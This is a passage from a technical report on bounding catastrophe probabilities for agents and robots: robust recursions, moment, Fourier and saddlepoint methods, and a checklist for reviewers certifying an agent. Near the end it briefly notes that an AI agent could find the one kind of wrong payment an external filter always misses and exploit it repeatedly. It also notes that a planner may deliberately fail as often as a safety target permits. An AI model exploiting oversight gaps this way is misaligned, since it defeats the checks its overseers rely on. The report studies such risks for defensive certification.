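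It is often easier to justify a limit on each transition probability than on a whole episode's likelihood ratio. The backward recursion can use such limits directly. For each state s and action a, let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of distributions over the next state that the evidence allows. The worst-case recursion is

Wₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(θk(s, a)) × max Σₛ′ p(s′) Wₜ₊₁(s′),

where the maximum is over distributions p in 𝒫(s, a). If the policy is unknown, a maximum over actions again replaces the average. When the set gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability, the inner maximum is easy to find. Start every next state at its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability to the states with the largest W first.

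By induction from the last step, W₁ is at least the exponential moment of every model whose transition probabilities stay within the sets, even if those probabilities change over time or depend on the whole history. In the running example, limiting the probability of a cost to 0.06 at each step gives M(θ) ≤ (0.94 + 0.06e^θ)¹⁰⁰ and a bound of 0.0056 at θ ≈ 1.02. This result covers an agent whose probability switches between 0.03 and 0.06 depending on earlier costs, but not the clustered example, where the probability after a costly step is 1/2.

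The recursion assumes that the transition probabilities in one state can take their worst values independently of those in other states. Researchers call such a set of models rectangular. If the errors in different states are linked, the recursion mixes probabilities that can't occur together. Suppose the three-step machine from the section on computing the value runs in an unknown season:

- In summer, a sound machine becomes faulty with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1.
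- In winter, a faulty machine stays faulty with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5.

With θ = log 2, M(θ) is 1.56 in summer and 1.31 in winter. The recursion combines summer's faults with winter's repairs and gives 1.60. This raises the bound on the probability that the total cost is at least 2 from 0.39 to 0.40. The bound is still valid because the recursion only adds models to the set.

Finding the exact worst case without the independence assumption can be very hard. Grand-Clément proves that computing a fixed policy's worst expected discounted reward over a general set of models is NP-hard. Any method for computing it could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a known hard problem that asks whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to the start.

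For step probabilities up to 0.06, the worst-case recursion gives 0.0056 and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives 0.033. The latter assumes that the probability is never below 0.05, since lower values also increase the mean of L². The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is six times larger because it replaces the limits on single steps with one number for the whole episode, which also allows models that concentrate their errors in catastrophic episodes. The step limits rule those models out. But the Rényi bound needs no new recursion, and P(A) can come from any method. With the exact nominal probability of 0.000136, order 6.27 gives 0.0011, much closer to the true 0.00092 than the recursion's 0.0056.

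The recursion can be too cautious when large errors are possible but rare. If any step might have a 0.5 chance of a cost, the worst case is 0.5 at every step, which gives a mean total of 50 and no useful bound. Grand-Clément describes a model called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", which limits the number of departures from the nominal probabilities in each episode. The state in the recursion then includes the number of departures remaining. If up to three steps anywhere in the episode can have a 0.5 chance of a cost, the bound for the running example is 0.0057. When used to choose a policy, the model also assumes that the agent can tell when a departure has occurred, which is often unrealistic.

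### Averaging over plausible models

Worst-case methods don't account for how plausible each model is. An alternative is to give each model a probability and average over them, but the result depends on whether the unknown model stays fixed. Suppose the step probability is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.06. If it is drawn afresh at every step, the chance of a cost at each step is still 0.05 and the exceedance probability doesn't change. If it is drawn once for the whole episode, the mean cost is still 5, but the exceedance probability is 0.00047, more than three times the nominal value. Most of that probability comes from episodes where the step probability is 0.06.

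For a fixed policy and a short list of models, we can run the recursion once for each model and average the values of M(θ). In this example, that gives a bound of about 0.0029. Running the recursion once with the average transition probabilities would give 0.00089, which is too low by a factor of three for this mixture.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as random and applies a risk measure to the resulting expected discounted return. Under fairly general conditions, the usual step-by-step recursion works only if that measure is the worst case, the best case or the average. It therefore doesn't work for an entropic measure of model uncertainty, which would lie between the average and the worst case.

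### Sets based on distance

Unlike likelihood ratios, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are, since it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) studies the worst-case probability of a rare event when probability can move a root-mean-square distance of at most δ from a normal model. This is known to equal the probability, under the normal model, of a larger event that includes every outcome within a certain distance of the original event. The paper contributes an efficient importance-sampling method for computing it.

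The worst-case probability can be far higher than the nominal one. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and shifting the whole distribution up by 0.1 raises this to only 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. But a limit of δ = 0.1 also allows a model that moves only the highest outcomes up to 5, which raises the probability to about 0.0027. Ahn and colleagues prove that for large x, the worst-case probability of exceeding x falls no faster than about δ²/x², although the nominal probability falls faster than exponentially.

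A set of models can be small by an overall measure of distance and still allow a much heavier tail. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) addresses this by calibrating the set with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest observations, so that the worst-case risk keeps the tail rate of the true distribution. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a Wasserstein counterpart of the entropic value-at-risk in which the size of the set is the agent's current uncertainty about the model. Like the entropic version, it does not directly limit the exceedance probability.

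### Errors outside every set

All the models in the sets described above have the same states and costs. Sets based on relative entropy or on Rényi divergence of order above 1 are narrower, because they contain only models that give probability zero to any event with nominal probability zero. If the nominal machine can never go from sound to broken beyond repair in one step, no finite limit on the divergence allows that transition. Upper limits on individual transition probabilities can allow it, but only if the model includes a "broken beyond repair" state, because changing transition probabilities cannot add an event the modeller left out, such as a fire.

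An omitted cost has the same effect. Suppose each costly step in the running example also causes damage of 1 that the model doesn't record. Eight costly steps are enough to reach a true total of 15, which happens in about 13% of episodes. The bound of 0.00089 is still correct for the recorded cost, but even the worst-case bound of 0.0056 is far too low for the true cost. Uncertainty about the size of a recorded cost is much easier to handle. M(θ) increases with every cost, so replacing each cost with an upper limit keeps the bound valid.

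If an episode leaves the model with probability at most η, Boole's inequality lets us add η to the bound. The evidence for η has to come from outside the model, for example from incident records of similar systems. With η = 0.001, the total bound can't fall below 0.001, however small the bound computed inside the model is.

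## Other ways to bound or compute the same probability

The Chernoff bound is one of several ways to bound the exceedance probability from a model of the agent. Some alternatives need less information, and others are tighter or exact. The table compares them on the running example of 100 steps and a catastrophic level of 15.

| Method | What it uses | Result | Ratio to true probability | Kind of result |
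|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | mean | 0.33 | 2,450 | upper bound |
| Cantelli's inequality | mean and variance | 0.045 | 330 | upper bound |
| Chernoff bound | M(θ) at the best θ | 0.00089 | 6.5 | upper bound |
| Best power-moment bound | mean of C¹⁸ | 0.00062 | 4.6 | upper bound |
| Saddlepoint approximation | M(θ) and its derivatives at the best θ | 0.000136 | 1.001 | estimate |
| Tracking the running total | the whole model | 0.000136 | 1 | exact |

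### Mean and variance

For a cost with mean μ and variance σ², and a catastrophic level c above μ, Cantelli's inequality is

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (c − μ)²).

To prove it, let t ≥ 0. If C ≥ c, then (C − μ + t)² ≥ (c − μ + t)². Markov's inequality applied to this square bounds P(C ≥ c) by (σ² + t²)/(c − μ + t)², which is smallest when t = σ²/(c − μ).

In the running example, this bound is 4.75/104.75, or about 0.045. No tighter bound follows from the mean and variance alone, because the agent from the first section that incurs a cost of 15 in 4.5% of episodes and 4.525 in the rest meets this one exactly.

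Cantelli's bound falls slowly as the catastrophic level rises. It equals δ when the level is √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3 standard deviations for a δ of 10% and about 1,000 for a δ of one in a million. For a normally distributed cost, the Chernoff bound reaches one in a million at 5.3 standard deviations. With 1,000 steps and a level of 150, Cantelli's inequality gives 0.0047 and the Chernoff bound gives 3.1 × 10⁻³¹.

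On the other hand, rare large losses hardly affect Cantelli's bound. With the added 0.00001 chance of a loss of 30 from the section on rare losses, it stays at 0.045, slightly below the plain Chernoff bound of 0.057. Splitting still gives a much tighter bound, 0.00090. Cantelli's inequality also allows negative costs and heavy tails, as long as the variance is finite.

Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, use the inequality to control a fleet. They limit the fraction of agents in an unsafe region at any one time, rather than an accumulated cost. They compute an approximate mean and variance of that fraction and require the margin to be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. The guarantee is rigorous only with added bounds on the approximation errors.

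In a test with electric cars, the probability that more than half the fleet would fast-charge at once was allowed to be at most 30%. A baseline that constrained only the mean violated the limit in 45% to 52% of 500 simulated trials. With 50 or more cars, Fu and Dubey's policies violated it in at most 8% of trials. In a separate grid test with ten agents, the simulated trials met both requirements although the Cantelli condition failed. Cantelli's inequality is therefore conservative even for events that are not rare.

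### Higher moments

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies to any power of C, so E[Cᵏ]/cᵏ is an upper bound on the probability for every whole number k. In the running example, the 18th power gives the tightest of these bounds, 0.00062.

Philips and Nelson pointed out in 1995 that the best power-moment bound is never worse than the Chernoff bound. The proof is short:

1. Let m be the smallest value of E[Cᵏ]/cᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, …. Then E[Cᵏ] is at least m·cᵏ for every k.
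2. Expanding the exponential gives M(θ) = Σₖ θᵏE[Cᵏ]/k!.
3. By step 1, this sum is at least m Σₖ (θc)ᵏ/k!, which equals m exp(θc).
4. Dividing by exp(θc) shows that the fixed-θ bound is at least m for every positive θ.

The gain is only 30% in the running example. It is larger when a loss can overshoot the catastrophic level, because powers grow more slowly than exponentials. With the added loss of 30, the seventh power gives a bound of about 0.01, compared with 0.057 for the plain Chernoff bound.

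Power moments are less popular because they are harder to compute step by step. The square of a sum has a cross term, so computing the second moment requires the first. Computing the 18th requires all 17 below it, so a recursion has to carry 18 numbers per state, whereas the exponential moment requires one number per state for each θ.

With an untrusted agent, the policy with the largest mean may not have the largest second moment. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments*, take the worst choice separately for each moment. They prove that this gives valid upper bounds, though the bounds can exceed what any single policy produces. The exponential recursion doesn't have this gap, because maximizing over actions gives the exact M(θ) of the worst policy.

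### Tracking the running total

The exact method adds the accumulated cost to the state. Let pₜ(s, x) be the probability of a catastrophe when the process is in state s at the start of step t and the cost so far is x. With nonnegative costs, p is 1 as soon as x reaches c. If the episode ends with x below c, p is 0. Otherwise,

pₜ(s, x) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) pₜ₊₁(s′, x + k(s, a)).

In the running example, x takes only the values 0 to 14 before a catastrophe, so the table has 15 numbers per step. This is fewer than the 18 moments the best power-moment bound needs.

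The method can also optimize over policies. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the exact worst-case probability over all policies, including those that react to the running total. Replacing it with a minimum gives the safest policy, which generally reacts to the running total, as in the shop example of Marthe and colleagues.

The table becomes too large when costs are measured in small units. If a loss of one million dollars is a catastrophe and costs are in cents, x can take 100 million values for every state. An agent with several budgets needs a running total for each, and the table needs an entry for every combination of totals in each state. This is why exact calculation is hard in general, as the complexity results in the section on computing the value show.

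Rounding every cost up to a multiple of some spacing h makes the table smaller and still gives an upper bound. Rounding raises the total over T steps by less than Th, so the computed probability is at most the true probability of reaching c − Th. For 100 steps and a level of 15, a spacing of 0.0015 shifts the level by at most 1% and requires 10,000 values of x. With a million states, the table holds 10 billion numbers per step, or 80 gigabytes in double precision. The exponential recursion needs 8 megabytes for each θ.

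### Fourier inversion for a fixed policy

For a fixed policy, the recursion for M(θ) can produce the whole distribution of C if θ is imaginary. Replacing θ with iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is a real number called the frequency, gives the characteristic function

φ(ω) = E[exp(iωC)].

Since exp(iωC) always has absolute value 1, φ is finite even for heavy-tailed costs. It also determines the distribution uniquely, as *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric* (2026) notes. If C is a whole number from 0 to N − 1, the probability of each total x is

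Pr(C = x) = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(2πj/N) exp(−2πijx/N), with j running from 0 to N − 1.

This works because the average of exp(2πij(C − x)/N) over j is 1 when C = x and 0 otherwise.

The running example has 101 possible totals, so 101 frequencies give the exact distribution. In practice, 30 are enough. The formula then adds together the probabilities of totals that differ by a multiple of 30, but the probability of a total of 30 or more is below 10⁻¹⁵.

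Each frequency requires one pass of the backward recursion. The overall work is similar to that of tracking the running total, but each pass stores only one complex number per state, and the passes can run in parallel.

Double-precision arithmetic leaves rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, so this calculation is too imprecise for very small probabilities, such as the 1.6 × 10⁻³² in the 1,000-step example. Replacing iω with θ + iω solves this. The inversion then gives Pr(C = x)exp(θx), and at the best θ the values near the catastrophic level are no longer tiny compared with the rest.

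The method fails when the planner also has to choose the policy. The exponential recursion can use a maximum because multiplying two values by the positive number exp(θk) preserves their order. Complex numbers have no such order, and multiplying by exp(iωk) rotates them. Choosing a separate policy at each frequency doesn't help, because the combined values of φ might not belong to any single policy.

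In *φTD*, Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by choosing actions with the highest mean return and using the characteristic function only to learn the return's distribution. They credit the frequency version of the recursion to Farahmand (2019). Their algorithm trains a model to match the two sides of the recursion at randomly sampled frequencies.

With a suitable weighting of frequencies, this is equivalent to minimising the squared Cramér distance, which is the area under the squared gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is a weak criterion for rare events. In the running example, moving every total of 15 or more down to 14 removes all catastrophes, but the squared Cramér distance between the original and altered distributions is only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

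### The saddlepoint approximation

The saddlepoint approximation replaces the sum over frequencies with a formula. At the best risk parameter θ*, M(θ* + iω)exp(−iωc) is largest at ω = 0 and falls off there roughly like a normal curve. Approximating it by that curve gives, for whole-number totals,

Pr(C = c) ≈ Chernoff bound / (s√(2π)),

where s is again the standard deviation of C under the tilted distribution. In the running example this is 0.0000994, and the exact probability of a total of 15 is 0.0000988.

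For the probability of reaching c or more, the simplest version is the Bahadur–Rao correction from the section on looseness. The Lugannani–Rice formula is more accurate. Let w = √(2 log(1/Chernoff bound)) and u = s(1 − exp(−θ*)). Then

Pr(C ≥ c) ≈ Q(w) + g(w)(1/u − 1/w),

where g is the density of a standard normal variable and Q(w) is its probability of exceeding w. Here w is 3.75 and u is 2.51, and the result is within 0.1% of the true probability. It needs only M(θ) and its first two derivatives at θ*.

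The Lugannani–Rice approximation isn't an upper bound, and the calculation doesn't show when it is inaccurate. Suppose the episode also has the 0.00001 chance of a loss of 30 and the catastrophic level is 36. The true probability is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, since the rare loss must coincide with at least six costly steps. The formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true value, because the tilted distribution has two peaks and is far from normal. The Chernoff bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is further from the true value but is a valid upper bound.

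### Programs with infinitely many states

The tables above cannot cover an agent whose state includes unbounded numbers, such as a position or a bank balance. The one-step inequality from the section on computing the value still works if U is defined by a formula and the inequality can be proved for all states at once. Researchers who analyse probabilistic programs (programs that make random choices) have automated the search for such formulas.

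Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations*, do this for the cost C that a program accumulates before it ends. They apply Markov's inequality to βᶜ, where β is e^θ in this report's notation. A companion paper by the same group, *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (2020), bounds the probability that a program violates a stated condition.

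One of its examples is a race. A tortoise starts at position x = 40 and moves one unit per round. A hare starts at y = 0 and in each round either jumps two units or rests, with equal probability. The hare wins if it reaches 100 before the tortoise does. The algorithm finds a bound in four steps:

1. Assume that U has the form exp(ax + by + d), with unknown numbers a, b and d.
2. Require U to be at least 1 wherever the hare has won, and at least its own expected value after one more round wherever the race is still on.
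3. Replace these infinitely many conditions with a finite list. With linear updates, it is enough to check the corners of the region of possible states and the directions in which the region is unbounded.
4. Minimise U at the starting state. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

The result is U = exp(−1.187x + 0.857y + 31.79), which bounds the hare's chance of winning by 1.52 × 10⁻⁷. (The published coefficient of y, 4.26, violates the one-step inequality; 0.857 satisfies it and gives the published bound.) The hare wins only if it jumps at least 50 times in 59 rounds, so the exact probability is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The algorithm found the ordinary Chernoff bound for that event from the program alone.

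For programs with linear updates and conditions, the algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds the best bound of this exponential form to any desired accuracy. The user also has to supply a region that contains all reachable states, which the researchers derived by hand in their experiments. They also tested a faster algorithm in theory, which replaces each exact exponential mean with a limit based on the range of a step. Here are some of the results:

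| Program and event | Earlier bound | Range-based algorithm | Complete algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adder, 25 or more above its mean | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Robot position, 1.8 or more above its mean | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Coupon collector, over 100 steps | 0.0060 | 0.10 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Coupon collector, over 300 steps | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Random walk, over 500 steps | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
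| Three-dimensional walk from (100, 100, 100) | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻²⁸¹ | 10⁻³²³⁰ |

The complete algorithm improved on the earlier bound in all 24 settings that had one, and never took more than two seconds. The range-based algorithm took 41 to 127 seconds, and its bounds for the robot, coupon and random-walk programs were looser than the earlier ones.

Hoeffding's inequality uses the mean and range of each independent step. In the running example, it gives a bound of exp(−2), or 0.135. This bound is very loose because a step's range doesn't reflect how rarely the step is costly.

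The improvements of thousands of orders of magnitude matter less in practice than they appear to, because a bound of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ is already far below the chance that the program's model of the world is wrong. The improvement for the coupon collector at 100 steps, from 0.6% to 0.007%, is more likely to change a decision.

Reversing the one-step inequality gives lower bounds on the exceedance probability, provided that U is bounded and the program is certain to end. A lower bound limits how loose the upper bound can be. Wang and colleagues present the first automated algorithm for such lower bounds.

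### Moment methods for programs

Wang, Hoffmann and Reps instead search for polynomial bounds on the mean, variance and higher moments of a program's cost in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (2020). In their main example, a walker takes steps drawn uniformly from between −1 and 2 until it has advanced a distance d. The analysis proves that the cost, which is the number of steps, has a mean of at most 2d + 4, a mean square of at most 4d² + 22d + 28, and a variance of at most 22d + 28.

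For d = 100, these limits give three bounds on the probability of needing at least 400 steps. An exponential function gives a fourth:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Markov's inequality, mean | 0.51 |
| Markov's inequality, mean square | 0.26 |
| Cantelli's inequality | 0.055 |
| U = exp(0.332(102 − x)), with x the position | 10⁻⁷ |

Using the variance instead of the mean square gives a much tighter bound, but it requires a lower limit on the mean as well as an upper limit on the mean square. Using the exponential function gives a far tighter bound still, because the number of steps has a light tail.

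Moments are more useful when the exponential moment is infinite. They can also be computed once and used in one formula for all deadlines, as Kura and colleagues do for a program's running time. For a program in which an adversary makes some of the choices, they prove that the chance of running for at least 400 steps is at most 6.84%.

Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, start from known moments instead of computing them. They consider systems with deterministic motion but an uncertain starting state, such as an orbiting object. Given some moments of the starting state, or intervals for them, they bound the highest probability of entering an unsafe region over all distributions that match. A sequence of increasingly large optimisation problems gives upper bounds that approach this worst case under mild conditions.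 As with the one-step inequality, the solution includes a function that proves the bound, but here it is a polynomial.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a program's variables. Its simpler method runs the loop exactly for a fixed number of rounds, then adds the probability that it hasn't finished. The resulting bound is always valid and converges to the exact answer if the program is certain to end. The second method searches for a bound that falls geometrically, which also bounds the moments and the tail, but such a bound doesn't exist for every program. Both methods work only for variables with nonnegative whole-number values.

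### Which method to try first

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Known model, and the total takes few values | Track the running total, with a maximum over actions if the policy is unknown |
| The same, but the policy is fixed and memory is short | Fourier inversion |
| Known model, finely varying costs or many states | Chernoff bound |
| One rare loss can cause the catastrophe | Splitting, with a Chernoff bound for the remaining costs |
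| Infinitely many states, linear updates | Search for an exponential U |
| Only the mean and variance are known | Cantelli's inequality |
| Infinite exponential moment, and splitting is impractical | Power moments, if they are finite |
| Only the totals of past episodes are known | Count catastrophes and compute a confidence limit |
| A quick estimate is enough | Saddlepoint approximation |

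## Judging whether the bound certifies an agent

Suppose a developer tells a reviewer that an agent's exceedance probability is at most 0.00097 per episode. The number alone is of little use, because it depends on what counts as a cost, what the agent can do and how its environment responds. A certificate includes these details so that a reviewer can check the bound without trusting the developer or its software.

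### What must come with the number

The table gives a complete certificate for the running example. It uses e^θ = 3 instead of the best value, so the reviewer can work with exact fractions.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Cost and catastrophic level | 1 for each costly step; catastrophe at a total of 15 or more |
| Policies covered | Any policy that satisfies the model below |
| Horizon | 100 steps from the start of an episode |
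| Risk parameter | θ = log 3, about 1.10 |
| Computed function | U = 1.1ʳ when r steps remain |
| Model and error set | Each step is costly with probability at most 0.05, whatever happened earlier |
| Confidence level | None if 0.05 is a known limit; for example 95% if it comes from data |
| Rounding | 1.1¹⁰⁰/3¹⁵ = 0.0009604, rounded up to 0.00097 |

Checking this certificate takes a few lines. A costly step multiplies the weight exp(θC) by 3, so each step multiplies it on average by at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1. U falls by exactly this factor with each step, so the one-step inequality holds, and U is 1 at the end. At the start U is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,781, and dividing by 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 gives the bound. The result has to be rounded up, because 0.00096 is slightly below the proven bound.

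A guarantee proved for a model carries over to the real system only if its assumptions hold there, but developers often describe the model and its error set poorly. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin's *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveyed 104 papers on software-controlled physical systems and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them. Assumptions about sensors were often vague, and the papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks.

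### The checks in order

The early checks need no calculation, and any of them can make the rest of the review unnecessary.

| | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the certificate to the deployed agent | The developer has since changed the agent, its tools or its permissions |
| 2 | List the possible harms and work out the recorded cost of each | A catastrophe has a recorded total below c, or a later refund can cancel a loss |
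| 3 | Compare the model's actions with the agent's | The agent can take an action missing from the model, or the calculation for an untrusted agent used a minimum over actions |
| 4 | Compare the horizon and starting states with actual use | The agent runs for longer or can start in a worse state |
| 5 | Test the one-step inequality using the most harmful probabilities in the error set | The inequality fails in a reachable state, or the developer tested only a sample of states |
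| 6 | Recompute the bound from U, θ and c | U is below 1 at the end, θ is negative, ρ(θ) is below the mean cost, or someone rounded down |
| 7 | Examine the evidence for the model | Data contradict an assumption, or the confidence level ignores a search over θ |
| 8 | Compare the bound with the target | The bound is higher |

Whether a change to the agent affects the bound depends on which policies the bound covers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that when developers update the language model inside an agent, they must re-estimate every probability that came from the old version's behaviour. A bound that takes the maximum over actions still holds after the update if the available actions and their effects stay the same.

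The cost should measure real consequences rather than the text an agent produces. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which treats the safety of language-model agents as a control problem, defines failure this way, for example by the effect of purchases on a user's bank balance. A cost that counts suspicious messages could stay at zero even if the agent spends all the user's money.

Ordinary episodes can reveal some false assumptions. In the running example, the variance of the total is 4.75 if the steps are independent, but about 13 in the clustered version from the section on looseness. About thirty episodes are usually enough to tell the two apart.

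### From one episode to a deployment

With the best θ, the bound for the running example is 0.00089 per episode. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes is at most 0.89. If the episodes are independent, this bound falls to 0.59, and the true chance is about 0.13. An agent that keeps its memory or leaves its environment changed may start the next episode in a different state, so the per-episode bound has to hold for the worst starting state.

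The reviewer can set a target per episode of τ/N, where τ is the highest acceptable chance of any catastrophe and N is the number of episodes that all copies of the agent will run in total. For 200 copies that each run 50 episodes a day for a year, N is 3.65 million, and a τ of 1% gives a target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The agent in the running example would meet this target if the chance of a costly step fell from 5% to 1.7%, or if the catastrophic level were 24 instead of 15. Certifying one week at a time raises the target to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, but allowing a 1% chance each week can add up to 52% over a year.

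The tolerance τ also has to cover errors in the certificate itself. The probability that a confidence limit is false counts only once, because a false limit is false for every episode, but the probability that events depart from the model counts at every step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper that argues for quantitative guarantees, calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, keeping the risk from model error below 0.2% requires an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

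A planner that must meet a target probability of safety may deliberately fail as often as the target allows if failing lowers its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that must reach its destination safely with probability 0.6 at the lowest cost. The standard method sometimes abandons a delivery deliberately because failed trips have a low cost. Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the cost of safe trips, and the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7 in 1,000 simulations. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer optimised the agent against the same limit that the certificate reports.

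### When the bound misses the target

A bound above the target doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. If the reviewer accepts a 20% chance of a catastrophe over 1,000 episodes, the target is 0.0002 per episode. The Chernoff bound of 0.00089 is above that target even though the true probability, 0.000136, is below it.

The right verdict in such a case is "unresolved". *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which tests certificates for learned policies on a power-grid storage problem, includes this verdict in one of its validation procedures. To conclude that an agent fails, the reviewer needs a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe that exceeds the target, or enough observed catastrophes to establish one.

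For an unresolved case, it makes sense to try the cheapest remedies first:

1. Search for a better θ, and split off any rare large losses.
2. Apply a proven correction if its conditions hold. In the running example this lowers the bound to 0.000142, which meets the target.
3. Compute the probability exactly by tracking the running total, or estimate it by sampling from the tilted distribution.
4. Collect more data if a wide error set accounts for most of the gap.
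5. Change the system by removing harmful actions, shortening episodes or stopping the agent before its cost reaches c.

Stopping the agent can help more than any improvement in the mathematics. No step in the running example costs more than 1, so a device that ends every episode when its total cost reaches 14 makes a total of 15 impossible. If the device fails in 1% of episodes, independently of the costs, the bound falls from 0.00089 to 0.0000089. The device must measure costs as they arise, and it can't prevent a catastrophe that happens in a single step.

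### Robots and other controllers

Certificates are most realistic for small systems and for machines whose dynamics and noise engineers understand well. Wang and Chapman give similar conditions for planning against the worst case, an approach that has been very successful in aerospace. Engineers must be able to bound the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds must not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use.

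Recent certificates for controllers mostly rely on inequalities other than the exponential one, but a reviewer faces the same questions. Fochesato and colleagues design a controller and its certificate together for linear systems with known dynamics and independent noise. If the noise has a known maximum, the certificate holds indefinitely instead of for the finite period described earlier.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) certifies a four-legged robot walking along a narrow corridor. The method adjusts each command so that the robot stays in the safe region at the next step with probability at least 0.9. Over 20 steps, this guarantees a safe run with probability only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The versions that learn the noise from samples give this guarantee with only 80% confidence. In 400 simulated runs per method, far fewer failed than the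 88% the guarantee permits.

Four of five runs succeeded when a real robot crossed a slanted, slippery ramp. This shows only that the failure rate is below about 66%, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing a safe run with probability 0.95 would require a failure probability of at most 0.26% per step. Meeting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 noise samples, according to a formula that Mestres and colleagues quote for one of their methods. Their simulation used 113. A stricter limit can also leave the controller with no acceptable command. The method also assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere, which may be false when only part of the ground is slippery.

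A stronger guarantee for one plan can still disappear when the agent replans. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, simulate a robot arm that inserts an object into a partly filled slot whose position is only roughly known. They limit the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which implies that each plan is safe with probability at least 0.95. But the arm replans repeatedly, and after 20 plans Boole's inequality gives no guarantee.

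Enwerem and colleagues also state that the guarantee applies to the exact solution of the planning problem, not to the sampling-based controller they run. The controller's results are encouraging, but they come from simulation rather than from the theorem. It succeeded in 82% of simulated attempts without any contact violations, compared with 55% for a risk-neutral version.

### AI agents

The method can work for an AI agent if something outside the agent confines it to a specified set of actions. Suppose an agent can submit at most 100 payments a day, and a separate filter lets each wrong payment through with probability at most 0.05, whatever happened earlier. If each wrong payment that gets through costs 1, the certificate at the start of this section covers every possible agent, including one that submits only wrong payments, so nobody needs to understand how the agent chooses its actions.

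The condition "whatever happened earlier" is the weak point. A filter that misses 5% of wrong payments in tests may do so because it always misses one particular kind. An agent that discovers that kind and keeps submitting it will almost certainly reach a total of 15, even though the tests measured the average correctly.

Nobody has a trusted transition model for language-model agents that browse the web, run code and deal with people. Bensalem and colleagues argue that these environments violate the assumption of known dynamics that many safety methods depend on. Each step also depends on the earlier conversation, so the steps in a record aren't independent samples. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate certified layers for checking the plan, the surroundings and the execution. If each layer works with probability 0.99, Boole's inequality guarantees that all three work with probability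 at least 0.97. Estimating these probabilities from an agent's records remains an open problem.

Some researchers fit a simpler model to the agent's visible behaviour. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats the agent as a black box and models the safety effects of its actions as a Markov process. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded behaviour and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the estimated probability of a safety violation is within ε of the true one. Such a guarantee is weak for rare events. If ε is 0.01, the true probability could be 1% even when the estimate is zero, and 1% is far above any of the targets calculated earlier.

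Few studies have addressed probabilistic safety for language-model agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists only one, ProbGuard. None of the studies it includes applied probabilistic model checking, which computes the probabilities of outcomes from a model, to a language-model agent's plans.

A neural network trained to predict the environment could supply the missing model. Yu (2026) reviews the literature on such networks in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can still lead to unsafe decisions. A network could predict ordinary steps almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rare ones that determine M(θ) in the exponential bound.

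There is also no agreed way to measure cost for these agents. Adding up a leaked password, a deleted file and a misleading answer requires a common scale. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly a social question and looks for ways to let the affected groups deliberate over it.

### The dispute over quantitative guarantees

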